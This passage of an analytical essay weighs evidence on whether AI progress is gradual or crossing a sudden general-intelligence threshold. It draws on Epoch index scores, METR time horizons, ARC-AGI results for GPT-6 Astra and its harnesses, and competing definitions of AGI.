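| If this is true | We should see | If it is false, we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Generality is all-or-nothing | Systems do badly on problems unlike their training data while improving on familiar ones, then improve in many unrelated fields at once | Scores on unfamiliar problems rise by degrees, and at different times in different fields |
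| General intelligence needs a brain-like learning algorithm | LLMs stall on long, open-ended projects whatever their size, and an obscure system on cheap hardware overtakes them within about two years | LLMs keep improving on such projects, and new methods start out weak, expensive and combined with LLMs |
| AI research has become self-sustaining | Progress in AI keeps accelerating when staff and compute stop growing | Progress slows soon after staff or compute does |

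None of the tests is conclusive. A new type of problem may be closer to the training data than it looks, since a game that seems original may be a mixture of two that the model knows. According to the essay, a weak general planner would also be nearly invisible, so years of smooth progress would neither refute the all-or-nothing view nor support it.

When somebody asked what the world would be like if no such threshold existed, the author answered that animals would vary much more in their mental abilities, people would be worse at applying what they know to new subjects, and parts of nature would be permanently beyond our understanding. The reply was that nature did begin as a mystery, which people came to understand through centuries of accumulated work. Both accounts fit the same history, but experiments on AI can test them better because researchers can vary one thing at a time. They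 could train a series of models of increasing size and look inside each for a mechanism that handles unfamiliar problems in every subject. If the all-or-nothing view is right, small models should lack this mechanism and some larger model should have it. Small models should already have weaker forms of it if the gradual view is right.

Investment in AI is also evidence. If progress is continuous, earlier systems should earn money and attract investment, whereas there is no particular reason to expect huge investment before a small team produces superintelligence from an obscure method. Greenblatt thinks the enormous investment of recent years is about twice as likely on the continuous view. On that estimate, someone who gave the sudden view even odds should now give it about one chance in three, but someone who was 90 per cent confident in it should still be about 82 per cent confident.

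## Have the strongest AI systems improved gradually, and have they crossed a threshold?

Investment is only indirect evidence of AI progress. Test scores are more direct, but they seem inconsistent. Measures that combine many tests have mostly risen steadily, while scores on some single tests have gone from almost zero to almost perfect in less than a year.

### Many tests in one number

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model takes all the tests in the index, so Epoch AI uses the overlap between models' tests to estimate the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, lists detecting sudden accelerations among its uses. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive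 anywhere on it.

The table shows each model that set a new record from June 2024 to June 2026, using scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Release | Model | Score | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.20 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 |
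| April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

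The two largest gains came from o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The 11 later gains average 1.8 points. Each score has a margin of error of about two or three points, so the small gains may not be real, but the two large ones almost certainly are.

The record rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Grace measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it equals. At the old rate, o1-mini was a jump of about 1.1 years, and o1-mini and o1 together were a jump of about 2.1 years. The combined jump is roughly the size of the sudden advance that Greenblatt thought had a 10 per cent chance of arriving before AI could fully automate AI research. But it came in two stages, and it is far smaller than the jumps of ten years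 or more that Grace counted.

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new ingredient. They sped up progress more than they caused a sudden jump in ability, and they were still LLMs, trained in a new way. This is how Greenblatt expected new methods to arrive. It is less certain when progress sped up than that it did. A separate analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale, and estimated that progress had sped up by 90 per cent.

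GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is not in the table, but Epoch has since scored it at 167. The trend line predicted 165.3 for that date, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend and well within the range. On a second combined index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 53 points, six more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra had relied on something nobody else had found, a rival would probably not have matched it in the same month.

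A combined index could miss a jump, however. Astra would have needed more than 170.8 points, over eight points above the previous record, to fall outside the range. An ability that helps on only one test in forty would barely change the total. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests, which raises scores by more than it raises ability. The equal spacing of the scale is also an assumption of the method. The tests establish fairly well which of two models is better, but much less well by how much.

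### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures time horizon in working time, a unit people already understand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

1. They collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, that a program can mark.
2. They pay skilled people to do most of the tasks and record how long they take.
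3. They run the model on each task six times.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
5. They read off the length of task at which the chance is 50 per cent.

A model with a time horizon of two hours therefore has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person, new to the project, two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the model's. Often the model succeeds on every attempt at some tasks of that length and fails on every attempt at others.

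In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 models with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

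The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. That is growth by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 a year, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting date of the trend it extends. Epoch noted that when it launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure since 2023.

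Steady doubling is smooth in one sense, because no single model is far above the trend. METR found that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that doubling the time horizon does not always take the same amount of improvement. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, and beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from moving through this easier range.

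METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so the fitted curve falls to 50 per cent success only at a length beyond that of the longest tasks.

A small change in a model's results can greatly change its estimated time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 per cent of two-hour tasks and 70 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The curve through these two points falls to 50 per cent at about 19 hours. If the model had succeeded on 75 per cent of the eight-hour tasks, the curve would fall to 50 per cent at 32 hours. In a set of 31 long tasks, the difference between 70 and 75 per cent is only one or two tasks. A sudden rise in the time horizon of a very strong model could therefore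 be noise, and a real jump could be hard to tell from noise.

The size of the improvement also depends on the success rate chosen. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data from October 2026, the time horizon at 50 per cent success more than doubled, from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three months later. The time horizon at 80 per cent success, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave the model unsupervised, rose by about 40 per cent, from 49 to 70 minutes.

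In November 2026 METR published a new version of its time horizon measurements, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, so this pattern is what you would expect if much of the recent progress came from it.

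The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI that, in real work, models can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's figures implied. This is strong evidence against using the time horizon to predict when AI will replace a researcher, but weaker evidence against steady progress, since the real-work figures still rose.

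### Speeding up behind closed doors

The public record also leaves out models that companies have not released. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the main result. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

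Epoch's public scores show a similar change for Anthropic alone. Its scores rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record across all companies shows no such change, because Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI and Google.

An apparent jump in public models may reflect steady progress inside a company that releases only some of its models, as happened with DeepMind's Go programs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Zvi says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

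Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were right, and progress depended only on research effort, progress should have sped up by far more than 1.9 times. Either the staff overestimate their gains or something else, such as the compute needed for experiments, limits the pace. The evidence supports an acceleration, which would make progress less gradual over time, but it does not show that small changes to a model produce large jumps in ability.

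### Tests that went from nothing to nearly everything

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, started by the AI researcher François Chollet and designed to measure how well a system handles problems it has not met before. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The leading models scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and 84.6 per cent in February 2026.

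ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The system has to explore to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games. A system loses marks if it uses more actions than a typical person, so its score measures how quickly it learns as well as whether it succeeds. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best score by an AI system was 0.50 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

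Earlier models had already made part of this climb. On ARC-AGI-2, models reached about 16 per cent in July 2025 and 54 per cent in December. Of two models released in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent. These rises are still very fast, but a score can rise this fast while general capability grows steadily. Part of the reason may be the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Another reason is that a test can distinguish only between models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

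Epoch's curves show how this works. They convert a model's score on the index into an expected score on each test, and have the form

test score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty))),

where s is the steepness of the test. Take a test with a difficulty of 160 and s = 0.5. A model with a capability of 154 gets about 5 per cent, one with 160 gets 50, and one with 166 gets about 95. The record takes about ten months to rise by 12 points. With s = 0.1, the same 12 points would raise the score only from 35 to 65 per cent.

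You can try this on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent, has about 155 points on the index, and Astra has 167. A curve with s = 0.48 passes through both results. It predicts about 9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has 161.1 points and scored 7.8 per cent. But it predicts only 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which has 161.6 points and scored nearly three times as much. General capability explains much of the rise, but some models are also better at this kind of task than their other results suggest. Four models are too few to support any further conclusion.

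ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". Its analysts saw Astra turn unfamiliar games into compact rules and invent a shorthand for objects, positions and plans. They had expected AI to need many more actions than people, but with the second harness Astra used fewer than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. They also noticed an almost yes-or-no pattern, in which a strong model that "understands" a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. Someone who believes in a general planner could reasonably cite this behaviour as evidence, because such a planner is supposed to plan with newly formed concepts.

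AI systems have also improved faster than expected at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how well Astra does when it has to answer such problems immediately. The researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would reach a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, which is years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all their problems.

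The all-or-nothing view also predicts that scores will rise in many unrelated fields at once, but Astra's did not rise equally. In OpenAI's own results, it still scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its gain on the combined indexes was well above average but not extraordinary.

### One model, two scores

The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes entirely from the harness, since the weights were the same. Under the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one request to the next, and loses the rest of its reasoning. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can still use them.

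| How hard Astra was set to reason | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than it did at maximum reasoning without the adapter. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, against $26,000 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown the same effect. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled Sol's scores. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

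Astra's measured capability therefore depends on whether it is tested with the standard harness or the adapter. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Supporters of the adapter argue that nobody would measure a person's intelligence after disabling their memory, and that customers use the model with its memory features. Both positions are reasonable, but a comparison has to use the same harness throughout. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter against Sol's 7.8 with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the rise is from 7.8 for Sol to 62.7 for Astra.

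The gap matters for step 3 of the argument, that engineers can build a general system by joining parts. A small change outside the network, with no further training, produced a very large gain on unfamiliar problems. Part of what an LLM lacked in these games was memory, which engineers could add from outside, as Salatiello's case for modular design would suggest. But the added memory holds the model's own reasoning, so it is useful only because Astra reasons well. The gap also shows that a system's performance can jump without any change to its model, at least on one test. It is unknown whether the same settings would help as much in work where the goal is unclear.

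Scores have risen again since October. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the adapter. In the annual competition for open-source programs that run without an internet connection, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in December 2026, and a different team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 73 per cent. The open programs matched the leading commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 about ten months after those models reached that level, so this does not look like a case of an obscure team finding a secret and overtaking everyone.

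### Claims that the line has been crossed

In early 2026 *Nature* published a commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that LLMs already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they can do, even though nobody is perfect or knows every field. Chen and colleagues think critics demand more of machines than of people.

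Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was more cautious when the company launched Astra on 3 September. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he suggested that people may look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with Astra. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said simply that AGI had arrived. Both men lead companies that profit if customers and investors believe AGI has arrived, though that doesn't make them wrong.

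A week later the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and organises conferences on general intelligence, compared the claims with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. In Turing's imitation game, a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In others, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, or a machine must do ordinary jobs. Researchers had tested Astra on mathematics, programming, computer use and much else, but not on several of the abilities that these tests require.

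The comparison also raises the question of what should count as one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which a stronger internal model had produced and Astra had helped to check. An achievement by one of OpenAI's models is not evidence that another has general intelligence, unless the claim is about all the company's models taken together.

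Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied to Huang with a test that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It lists ten very different tasks, such as understanding a new film well enough to discuss its characters, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because the test is fixed in advance, nobody can change the standard after seeing the results. But very few people could pass eight of the ten tasks.

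ARC Prize also declines to call Astra AGI, even though Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC Prize's own test. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whether Astra is as efficient as people depends on the measure. It needed fewer actions, but the run cost thousands of dollars, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses is worth less than a tenth of a cent per game.

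### Why the verdict depends on the definition

Researchers have tried to replace such disputes with a score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It draws on the tradition of mental testing that produced g to divide thinking into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

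GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, because its weights don't change between conversations. Adding up the scores can hide how much this matters. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on that one would score 90 per cent, but it could never learn a job by doing it. If abilities are like organs, as Yudkowsky argued, the scores should be multiplied, and that system would get zero. The choice of method also changes how progress looks. It looks steady from GPT-4 to GPT-5 if the scores are added, but if they are multiplied, both models get zero, and the total will jump once a strong model can store long-term memories, even if its other nine abilities haven't changed.

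Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, rates AI systems separately on breadth and skill. A system is either narrow or general, and it has one of five levels of skill above "no AI". An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. The next two levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires better performance than any human. To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and found no competent AGI.

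This avoids a single yes-or-no answer and is designed to allow for gradual progress, but the word "most" is open to dispute. A system that beats the median skilled adult on 60 tasks out of 100 is competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten. The list of tasks matters as much as the cut-off. Astra would rank higher on a list with many mathematics problems than on one with many tasks like the philosophical arguments in METR's tests.

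Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that the meaning of “AGI” has shifted in a similar way. Its early users wanted machines with a broad range of abilities, but many people now use it for machines that surpass humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google still defines it by breadth, and says that AGI arrived with the first large language models because you could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early LLM was general but not very good. He also says that LLMs, unlike people, have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Han and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, but his case for generality doesn't depend on that claim.

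Two pioneers of the field disagree with him. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less than the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does what he could do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

| Definition of AGI | Have AI systems met it? |
|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, since the first large language models |
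| DeepMind's "emerging" level | Yes, by 2023 |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Disputed, and depends on the list of tasks |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown |
| Full marks on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not by GPT-5, which scored 57 per cent |
| At least eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, according to Marcus |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not claimed, despite Astra's results |

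The claim by OpenAI's president is hardest to check against the company's own definition. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of real professional work, according to an EconoTimes report on Astra's two scores (2026).

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI and Astra met it, that would not show that AI had passed a sharp threshold. A child who grows steadily will one day be tall enough for a fairground ride, without a growth spurt that day. The people who say AGI is here do not describe a sudden jump in ability. Agüera y Arcas dates its arrival to models that could barely write a coherent page, Chen's group to models of early 2026 at the latest, and Brockman to about the time of Astra. A sudden change in general ability should have been easier to date.
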